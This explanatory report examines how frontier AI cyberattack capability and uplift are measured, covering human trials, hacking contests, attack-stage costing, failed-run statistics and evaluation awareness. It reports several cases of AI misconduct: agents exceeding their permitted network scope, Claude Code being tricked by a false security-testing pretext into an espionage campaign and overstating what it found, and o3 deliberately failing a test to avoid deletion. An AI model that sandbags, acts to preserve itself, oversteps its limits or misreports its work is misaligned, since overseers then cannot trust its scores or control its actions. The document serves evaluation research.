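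The incidents also affect how much the simulated evidence can be trusted, because testers interpret a score on the assumption that the agent stayed within the test. OpenAI has described an AISI evaluation that began in July 2026, in which agents sometimes went beyond the permitted scope even though their instructions said which networks they could attack. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. An agent that obtains a flag from outside the permitted network may have shown considerable skill, but not the skill the tester meant to measure.

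AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. That protects other organisations and makes the score easier to interpret, but it makes the test less like a real attack, in which an agent could look up documentation, download other people's exploits and rent more computers.

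## What evidence shows that a model gives attackers uplift?

An uplift criterion calls for comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but few researchers have done this for cyberattacks. Most evidence of uplift comes instead from hacking contests, models' scores on separate parts of an attack, and investigations of real intrusions.

### The ideal trial

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help novices steal a company's customer database. It recruits 200 people who can program but have never broken into a network, and gives the model to half of them, chosen at random. Everyone has a week to attack the same simulated company and can consult the same ordinary websites. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled, so if their results differ by more than luck can explain, the model caused the difference.

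If 30 of the 100 people with the model succeed, and 12 of the 100 without it do, the uplift in success rate is 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values compatible with this result, runs from 7 to 29 points. The developer can be fairly sure that the model helps, but can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

Speed is harder to compare. Counting how many of the 100 people in each group had finished by the end of each day is safer than averaging the times of those who succeeded. The model may have helped weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up. They are likely to be slow, so they can raise their group's average even if the model made everyone faster. To compare cost, the developer can divide each group's total spending, including spending on failed attempts, by its number of successes.

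The developer would need another trial, with harder targets, to find out what experts gain.

### Why such trials are rare

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how language models affect human performance. Six of the 16 studies they discussed were mainly about biology, and the other ten were spread across cybersecurity, software engineering, medicine and other fields. The median study had 110 participants.

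A trial of that size can reliably detect only a large effect. With 55 people in each group and success rates near 50%, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 points. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% with the same reliability would take about 1,500 people in each group. A developer might find that many novices, but not enough people who can write an exploit for a modern browser.

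Experts also differ greatly in skill, which makes small trials even less reliable. If two of a trial's ten experts are far better than the rest, and chance puts both in the group without the model, the model may appear to worsen performance. One solution is for each expert to work on one target with the model and a similar target without it, in random order, and to compare the two scores. If experts' scores on the two targets have a correlation of 0.7, this design needs only about 15% as many people as one with separate groups. But the targets must be equally difficult, and experts may learn something from the first target that helps with the second.

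Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) tested whether Llama 3 gave people uplift. About 62 volunteers, some novices and some experts, attempted one challenge with only the internet and then another with Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift for either group. Everyone used the model second, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of practice. The result also applies to a model that is now more than two years old.

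Any trial of a language model will go out of date quickly, because developers release models faster than researchers can test them on people. A developer may also update a model or its filters during a trial, so that early and late participants use different systems. Paskov and colleagues identified nine difficulties and considered only this one specific to language models. Researchers can avoid it by using a fixed version, but that version may be obsolete before they publish.

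Studies can also underestimate uplift if people in the control group use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. If a fraction *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of the model, the measured uplift shrinks from *p*₁ − *p*₀ to (1 − *c*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀). For example, if 30% of the group does so, a true uplift of 20 points is measured as 14.

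Strictly enforcing a ban on AI when measuring the baseline can exaggerate uplift. Many programmers now work with AI every day and may be out of practice without it, so a trial that takes it away might measure a lower baseline than the same people would have achieved in 2021. This matters for Google DeepMind's threshold, which uses a baseline without generative AI.

Outsiders don't see every result, either. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies.

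### RAND's trial of 2025 models

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, which AISI commissioned, comes closest to the ideal. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. RAND gave half of the participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

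On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. RAND describes its estimates for completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant, which means they are compatible with no uplift, but they may also be compatible with a large uplift. For example, if the trial had 39 novices in each group and AI raised their completion rate from 40% to 58%, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 40 points. The trial therefore provides little evidence of uplift, but it doesn't show that uplift was small.

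The harder chains were less informative because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI. Both a useless model and one that got everyone through most of a chain would produce this result. RAND did find that novices gained most on the early questions in each chain. It calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some of the basic skills, or the motivation, to continue.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also not statistically significant. These figures exclude people who didn't finish, so they may understate the speed gain if AI helped slower people finish.

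The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. Testing with safeguards on is useful for estimating what criminals can get from a public chatbot. It is less useful for a capability threshold, because the developer is deciding whether the model needs safeguards and should test it without them.

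A short trial can also miss what people learn from a model over months. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one inexperienced person who used an AI security tool for almost a year, then compared that person's performance on five challenges with other competitors'. A single case can't establish the size of the effect, but the study's length is more realistic than an afternoon in a laboratory, because criminals can work for years.

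By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range on its own. No published randomised cyber trial with human participants appears to have used a model released in 2026. Sperisen and colleagues instead tested newer models without human participants, by giving RAND's challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People with 2025 chatbots had almost always failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours. RAND's researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge, and intervened only to get around hung processes.

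This result strongly suggests uplift. The study had no new human group, but the earlier participants provide a baseline near zero for the harder challenges. If novices can install Claude Code and type the same prompts, their success rate should be close to the agent's. RAND assumed they can, but noted that some non-technical users may find installation daunting. A trial with ten people in each group could test this assumption, because nine successes against none would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

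Such a trial would need to reset its targets carefully. In RAND's retest, one model saved time and money by using progress a different model had left on the target system.

### A contest between teams with and without AI

Hacking contests attract far more people than trials do. In November 2025, the training platform Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges and separate categories for human teams and teams with AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the 120 active AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 active human teams.

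The 27-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 36, so selection explains it much better than chance does. Teams chose their own category, and people who connect an AI agent to a hacking platform may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. A larger contest would not remove this bias.

In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams overall, but only 1.7 times among teams that solved at least one challenge. Much of the overall gap may therefore reflect human teams that tried something and gave up. Among the top 5% of teams, AI teams' solve rate was 1.69 times that of human teams, although the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

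The pattern for speed was different. The best AI teams finished challenges about four times faster than the best human teams, but Help Net Security reports that AI teams in general were slightly slower. If AI caused these differences, it helped weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams work faster. A developer that measured only success rates would miss much of the stronger teams' gains.

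NeuroGrid also doesn't show how much the people in the AI teams contributed. The agents worked under human oversight, which could mean anything from occasional approval to constant direction.

### The same model, alone and with people

Tang, Janis and colleagues came closer to separating the two contributions in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). They held a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant that ran Claude models. They also tested four autonomous agents, running the same models, on the same challenges.

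The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours, for roughly $95. That score would have placed it second among the human teams, and Claude Code with the same model would have come third.

Users often limited what the assistant could achieve. They had told the researchers that they planned to work with it step by step, but mostly they pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. In effect, they relayed commands and output between the model and the computer, more slowly than a direct connection would have. People with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 62% for those with more experience.

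This does not mean that models work best without people, because most of the 41 participants were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three rated themselves as experts in its subjects. The best participants gave the model ideas it lacked, such as a hunch that a server was delaying its replies on purpose. Human teams also solved a larger share of the reverse engineering challenges, which involve working out what a program does without its source code, than the agents did. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend "pair hacking", in which an agent does most of the work and a person occasionally checks or redirects it, though they did not test this approach.

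The comparison has other weaknesses. The agents could install tools and run commands directly, while the students used a chat window, so the two groups differed in software as well as in the amount of human help. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge. The researchers describe no control group without AI, so their results can't show how much the assistant helped the students.

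*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) has more skilled participants and a more realistic target. It had professionals and AI agents look for weaknesses in a live company-style network. An agent called ARTEMIS compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost. But the network's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, and the study had too few participants for reliable statistical tests. It also didn't compare professionals working with and without an agent, so it is better evidence about an attacker who would otherwise hire a professional than about what a professional gains from AI.

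To measure both uplift and the value of steering, a study needs the success rates of the expert alone, the model alone, and the two together. If the expert succeeds in 20% of attempts, the model in 10%, and the two together in 60%, the expert's uplift is 40 percentage points, and steering raises the model's success rate by 50 points. Tang and colleagues measured students working with AI and agents working alone, but not students working alone. The ARTEMIS study measured professionals and agents working separately, but not together.

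### Costing an attack stage by stage

Google DeepMind developed a method for estimating uplift without having people use a model. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) breaks real attacks into stages, identifies those that require the most resources from attackers, and tests whether a model can carry them out. Google has since used versions of this approach to assess its Gemini models.

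Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift gives people skills they lacked, so more of them can carry out sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift lets attackers do what they already do faster or on a larger scale. The researchers list new risks from autonomous systems separately, though an agent that works unattended could provide either kind of uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, after examining more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of past incidents. They then estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days each stage would take a typical Google security expert, and the researchers converted these into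 money using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malware or exploit | 35.9% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% | 4 of 13 |
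| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 9.8% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 of 13 |

These shares limit how much a model can cut the cost of an attack by helping with only some stages. If it made weaponisation free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If it made reconnaissance free as well, the cost would fall to about 45% of the original, a 2.2-fold reduction. Google's threshold at the time required a tenfold reduction, so a model would have to cut costs across almost the whole attack to reach it.

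The calculation measures throughput, since it assumes an attacker who can already complete every stage. For an amateur who can't write an exploit, help with weaponisation is worth far more than 36% of the cost, because they couldn't carry out the attack without it. The experts estimated costs for a skilled Google employee, so their figures are of little use for predicting how a novice would fare.

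The estimates are also fragile. Only one or two experts initially estimated the cost of each attack, and removing just the SolarWinds attack lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges that required skills relevant to these bottlenecks. The model worked alone and could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks.

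The test alone can't support that conclusion about speed and scale. The method calls for measures of cost reduction, such as how long a task takes with AI compared with a person using other tools, but the results are success rates for a model working alone. A 30% success rate on malware challenges doesn't mean that a malware developer saves 30% of the work.

Suppose that a piece of malware takes a developer 40 hours to write. The developer first asks the model, which produces a working version 30% of the time, and spends four hours checking the result. The working versions save 12 hours on average, so the net saving is eight hours, or 20%. Now suppose that the model's failed versions are good enough to halve the remaining work. They save another 14 hours on average, which raises the net saving to 22 hours, or 55%. The model's score is 30% in both cases, so someone has to watch developers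 use the model to tell the two cases apart.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) makes the same kind of inference, but more explicitly. It builds a statistical model of attacks without AI, then maps scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to changes in the risk. For one scenario, the mapping came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The experts also gave confidence intervals, which show how uncertain they were, but they may all be wrong in the same direction. Human trials could reveal such an error, for instance if experts were asked to predict RAND's results before seeing them.

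The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to look for bottlenecks where AI could help attackers. This makes sense even if the savings are uncertain, because a trial is too expensive to run on every task and the stage method at least identifies the tasks where a saving would matter most. RAND recommends focusing measurement on bottlenecks for the same reason.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to do something dangerous with a model and report how far they got. It is the best test of a model steered by an expert, because the tester can do the steering. But as Paskov and colleagues note, red-teaming often lacks the controls needed to estimate what the model contributed. An excellent hacker who uses a model to break into a hardened system might have succeeded without it.

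OpenAI's work on Firefox doesn't show how many of the 81 flaws its researchers would have found in the same time without GPT-6 Cyber, so the model's uplift can't be calculated. An exact figure may be unnecessary if the difference is very large. If a team usually found two such flaws a year and then found 81 in a few weeks, something almost certainly helped it. Developers could make this evidence much stronger by recording what each expert achieved in the months before getting the model, and by having the experts work on a few comparable targets without it.

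### GTG-1002 and observed misuse

Real-world attacks avoid some of these problems because the attackers have real skills, real targets and a reason to use whatever works. But there is rarely a comparison with attackers working without AI. The 12,000 attempts in Google's data include requests for AI to research known flaws, write more persuasive phishing emails and fix malicious scripts. These requests show what attackers wanted from AI, but not whether they got it or could have done the same work without it.

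The best-known case is an espionage campaign by a group called GTG-1002. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic attributed 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing exploits, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data by value. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords on other machines, and what data to take.

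Claude's share of the work gives only a rough idea of how large the throughput uplift might be. If Claude replaced human work hour for hour, leaving people with 10–20% of it, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude may have done a lot of scanning that a skilled person would have skipped. The operators also had to check its results, since some passwords it reported obtaining did not work and some findings it reported as important were public information.

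There is much less evidence of capability uplift. The group relied mainly on common open-source hacking tools, and a state-backed team could probably have carried out the same intrusions with more people.

Outside security researchers questioned Anthropic's account. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack and check claims about it. It also had not published the logs behind its 80–90% estimate, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the estimate was based on commands, hours or something else. Some critics also thought that a few successes with familiar tools did not justify the attention the campaign received.

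Investigators could better estimate uplift by comparing how many intrusions each operator carried out before and after the group adopted Claude. Anthropic can see only activity on its own service, so it would need data on the group's earlier campaigns from victims, security companies or intelligence agencies.

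## Can tests of the model acting alone show that a threshold has not been crossed?

To rule out a threshold, a developer must show that its model has not crossed it, which takes stronger evidence than failing to show that it has. Most published cyber tests have the model work alone. A low score on such tests cannot rule out an uplift threshold, however many whole attacks the model fails to complete. It can rule out an autonomy threshold, but only with more failed runs and more careful testing than most evaluations include. Developers may therefore be wrong to treat a low score as proof of safety.

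### Alone and together

Suppose a tester measures three success rates on the same attack. The model alone succeeds in a fraction *A* of attempts, a person alone in a fraction *H*, and the two together in a fraction *J*. The person's uplift is *J* − *H*.

A person with access to the model can hand it the whole task or ignore it completely. As long as they choose the better option, they do at least as well as either would alone:

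*J* ≥ max(*A*, *H*)

The uplift is therefore at least *A* − *H*. If a model succeeds alone in 60% of attempts, a novice who would succeed in 1% without it gains at least 59 percentage points by giving it the goal and letting it work. A professional who already succeeds in 70% may gain nothing.

A low solo score is much less informative, because the inequality sets a minimum for *J* but no maximum. If *A* is zero, *J* can still be anything from *H* to 100%.

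People don't always choose well. The students Tang and colleagues observed mostly relayed messages between the model and the computer, and a person and a model working this way may do worse than the model alone. The inequality describes what a sensible user could achieve, which is usually the right quantity for a threshold because a criminal who gets poor results one week can try another method the next.

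### A five-stage attack

The earlier example of the customer database theft can be reduced to five stages. In this version, the model is good at every stage except getting the data out without setting off an alarm, which is the stage the expert does best.

| Stage | Model alone | Expert alone | Whichever is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way in | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Exploit a flaw | 90% | 50% | 90% |
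| Gain administrator rights | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Reach the database | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Copy the data out unnoticed | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Whole attack | 3% | 5% | 52% |

The success rate for the whole attack is 0.9⁴ × 0.05 for the model, 0.5⁴ × 0.8 for the expert and 0.9⁴ × 0.8 for the pair. A tester who ran only the model would report that it completes about one attack in 30. But using the model would raise the expert's success rate from one in 20 to more than one in two.

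The model's weakness at getting the data out makes no difference to the pair unless the model becomes better than the expert at that stage. As the model's chance of getting the data out rises from 0 to 80%, its solo score rises from 0 to 52%, but the pair still finishes 52% of attacks. The model's usefulness to the expert depends on how good it is at the other four stages, which the solo score barely reflects.

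| Model's chance at each of the first four stages | Model alone | Pair | Expert's uplift | Chance that ten solo runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 52% | 47 points | 72% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 19% | 14 points | 89% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 5% | None | 97% |

Ten failures are the most likely result in every row. They hardly help a tester distinguish a model that is useless to the expert from one that multiplies the expert's success rate by ten.

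These figures are based on the assumptions that success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next, and that the person and the model can hand work to each other without extra work. Neither is quite true. Some companies are better defended than others at every stage, and an expert who takes over a half-finished intrusion has to work out what the model has done.

If the stages aren't independent, the numbers change a good deal, but the pair still finishes many more attacks than the model alone. The model alone can't finish more than 5% of attacks, because it gets the data out only 5% of the time. The pair does worst if no attack would fail at more than one stage. Its failures then add up to 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 60% of attacks, and it still finishes 40%. The expert's own rate is less certain, and could be as high as 50% if the same companies defeated the expert at each of the first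 four stages. The uplift would then be much smaller than 47 points.

The example also casts doubt on a common shortcut, which is to test a model in the "easiest" scenarios and infer that if it fails there, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as a way for a developer to argue that a model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk. One such scenario tests whether the model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

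But if a novice with a 5% chance of success at every stage uses the model from the first table, the two together complete only 3% of attacks, because neither can reliably get the data out. The expert's success rate rises by 47 percentage points with the same model, so a trial with novices would miss nearly all the uplift. The shortcut works when a more harmful attack needs a more capable model, but not when the attacker supplies the skill the model lacks.

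### What weak steered results imply about autonomy

Because *J* is at least as large as *A*, any upper limit on *J* is also an upper limit on *A*. If skilled people steer a model through 100 attempts and all fail, the model would probably succeed very rarely on its own. A well-run steered test can therefore provide evidence that neither criterion is met, while a solo test of the whole attack can provide such evidence only for the autonomy criterion.

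The exception is when people make the model less effective. An expert may dismiss a correct lead, or stop work after eight hours when an agent would have continued overnight. The software can also limit what people achieve with the model, as the chat window may have done for Tang and colleagues' students.

To guard against this, the tester can let the model work alone at first, bring in the expert only when the model has given up or used up its budget, and log every intervention. The successes before the first intervention give *A*, and all the successes together give *J*. But an expert who takes over a failing attempt may achieve less than one who chose the direction from the start, so the tester should also run some attempts with the expert involved throughout.

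### Testing each stage separately

Defenders of autonomous-only testing can reasonably reply that testers should test each stage as well as the whole attack. A tester can give the model a network where someone has already found the way in and see whether it can exploit the flaw, then give it administrator rights and see whether it can reach the database. If the model fails every stage even when the earlier ones have been completed for it, a person would gain little by handing it any of them, so large uplift is less likely. In the five-stage attack, these tests would have immediately shown that the model was strong at four of the stages.

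Many cyber ranges let a model attempt later steps only after it completes earlier ones. In RangeBench, a set of 1,148 simulated networks described in *RangeFactory* (2026), an agent must break into the earlier layers of a network before it can reach the deeper ones. If a model gets stuck early, as Claude Mythos Preview initially did on AISI's industrial range, the test doesn't show how well it would do on the later stages.

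Stage tests also need enough runs. If a model fails all ten runs at a stage, its true success rate there could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about once in 20. This uncertainty hardly matters for a novice with a 5% chance at each stage, because even a model with a 26% chance at all five stages would finish only about 0.1% of attacks.

Running more test attempts matters more when a gang lacks a single skill. Suppose its members have a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 2% chance at the fifth, so they complete 1.3% of attacks. A model with a 26% chance at the fifth stage would raise this to 17%. If the model failed 60 times in a row at that stage, the upper limit on its success rate there would fall to 5%, and the upper limit on the gang's overall success rate would fall to about 3%. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore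 concentrate on the stages where skilled people are scarce.

A model that fails at every stage may still help an attacker in ways the tests don't detect. It may be unable to write a working exploit but able to explain why the attacker's own exploit keeps crashing. Or it may search 5,000 functions, correctly pick out 20 that look suspicious, and then fail to exploit any. A pass-or-fail test gives it zero, although it has done most of the search for a person who can take over. Success rates also don't measure gains in speed.

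Testers can recover some of this information with hints. Goemans and colleagues describe a format between fully automated tests and human trials, in which an evaluator gives the agent some hints or oversight. A tester could start with no hints, add them one at a time, and record the smallest hint that lets the model continue. If "try the backup server" is enough, many experts could have supplied it. If the model still fails with a page of instructions, the case against uplift is much stronger. But measuring speed or the value of advice still requires human participants, and Goemans and colleagues accept that a lack of reliable data from human trials makes this kind of argument less credible.

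### How little a failed run proves

A test of a model acting alone fits the wording of an autonomy criterion such as OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers what a model can do without human intervention. Even so, a model's failure on such a test is only weak evidence that it has not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because attackers' tools and techniques keep improving. Yet if a model scores below preset levels on automated tests, the framework lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The group may, but need not, ask for expert red-teaming or outside assessments.

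These positions are compatible only if the marks are far enough below the thresholds that a model could be noticeably more capable than its scores indicate and still not be dangerous. A wide margin might be enough for Critical. It works less well for High, which on the broad reading includes help to human attackers, because a model can score close to zero on whole attacks when acting alone and still give experts a large uplift.

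The number of runs also limits what a test can rule out. After *n* failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. An attacker can keep trying, and a method that works 5% of the time will work at least once in 20 tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who ran the same method ten times would see only failures about 60% of the time.

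| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

Published tests tend to make few attempts at any single target, which puts them near the top of this table. *RangeFactory* gives each model one run at each network under each set of conditions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another benchmark of simulated attacks, scores agents on three attempts per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses five, and counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it at least twice, to exclude lucky successes. A method that works 5% of the time would miss that standard about 98% of the time. These choices are sensible for comparing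 models, where the average over many tasks matters and a fluke is misleading, but an attacker who succeeds by luck still gets the database.

The calculation for 20 tries assumes that each try is independent of the others. A model that lacks an essential skill will fail every time, and a company that notices the first attempt may block the second. But a thief can try 20 different companies instead.

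A tester can decide how many runs are enough by considering how much a successful attack would cost. If each run costs *c* dollars and all *n* runs fail, the success rate is at most about 3/*n*, so an attacker would have to pay at least about *cn*/3 for each success. The tester has paid *cn*, so showing that a successful attack would cost at least a given sum in computing requires spending about three times that sum on failed runs.

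GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened range cost $168. Ten failures at that price would show only that a success costs more than about $650 on average. Showing that the average is at least $100,000 would take about $300,000 of failed runs, which a large AI developer can afford more easily than a university. A developer could use this lower bound directly for the cyber tier in METR's template, which compares the cost of an automated attack with the cost of hiring human experts.

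### Runs that stop too early

All this assumes each run is long enough. *AgentCyberRange* stops an agent after two hours, or earlier if it has used 150 steps on a website or 500 inside a network. *RangeFactory* allows 300 turns and one hour. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours on the hardened range, so a two-hour limit would have turned at least half of its 12 successes into failures, and probably all.

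Until late 2025, longer runs rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests by the institute and Irregular, found that recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

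In AISI's tests, models' success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so another doubling would bring the rate to about 35% if the trend continued. Cost is a weak reason to cut a run short, since AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from repeating runs across many tasks.

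Testers can check whether they have stopped too early by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* calculates the slope as

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score in percentage points and *g* is the gain expected from a tenfold increase in tokens. The paper treats a slope below 1 point as weak growth. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is about 10 points, so the tester has not found the model's limit. On AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million.

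A flat curve is better evidence of inability, but it can also mislead. The paper warns that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of a model's memory can all produce a plateau. A model that never completes the attack will also have a flat line at zero, whether it fails early or one step from the end. Measuring partial progress, as AISI does with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, helps to distinguish these cases.

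### Elicitation and the attacker's resources

A tester can allow plenty of time and still get less from a model than an attacker would. Goemans and colleagues argue that how much effort testers should put into elicitation (drawing out the model's abilities) depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. If the attacker is well-resourced, they say testers should give the model tools and agent software, fine-tune it (train it further) on relevant examples, and keep refining the set-up on practice tasks until the remaining failures reflect the model's real limits and more work brings little improvement.

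A state intelligence service may still get more out of the model than testers do. For example, it might train the model on a private database of software flaws. Testers can't reproduce this advantage, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold conservatively, to leave a margin for attackers who get better results.

*RangeFactory* counts a refusal as a failure, but refusing a task isn't evidence that a model can't do it. Someone who stole the model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. For its threshold tests, OpenAI aims to use versions that almost never refuse.

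### Models that recognise tests

Models might also deliberately perform below their ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, a model must be able to tell a test from real use.

Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions, and asked questions such as whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers beat its predecessors. On an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues built on, models scored up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools, a category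 that includes most cyber tests.

This shows only that models recognise tests when asked. In a real evaluation, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would, and that recognising a test and acting on that are separate abilities.

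There is at least one clear case of sandbagging, though. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. Cyber tests don't normally come with such a note, but a model could learn from public frameworks that high scores lead to restrictions.

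Recognising a test could also raise a model's cyber score. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that would refuse to attack a real hospital might attack an obviously fake one. This error would not lead a developer to wrongly rule out a threshold, because it makes the score too high.

Reading transcripts does not reliably show whether a model has recognised a test. According to O'Brien, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests correctly less often (72%) but mentioned being tested more often (11%).

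*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Alignment tests are particularly vulnerable because they measure how a model chooses to behave. For capability tests, fine-tuning is a partial remedy. Goemans and colleagues argue that a sandbagging model could not easily keep failing after testers had trained it on successful examples, unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped. They suggest monitoring the trend across the model's family to help rule out such a jump. Poor training examples might still fail to bring out the model's full ability.

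Testers with access to a model's internal workings can check for sandbagging more directly, by adjusting the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If such an adjustment sharply improved a model's hacking score, the tester would have good reason to distrust the original result. When testers can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI's framework calls for a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

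### What a ruling-out argument would contain

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the inability argument that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans and colleagues break this argument into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and "defeaters" (reasons it might be false). The same structure could be used for cyber thresholds.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
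|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the attackers and targets in the threshold | A list of attackers, targets and stages, reviewed by outside specialists | A plausible attack missing from the list |
| The model can't complete the attack alone | Enough failed runs to make a success unaffordable, and scores that have levelled off | One unaided success, or scores still rising at the largest budget |
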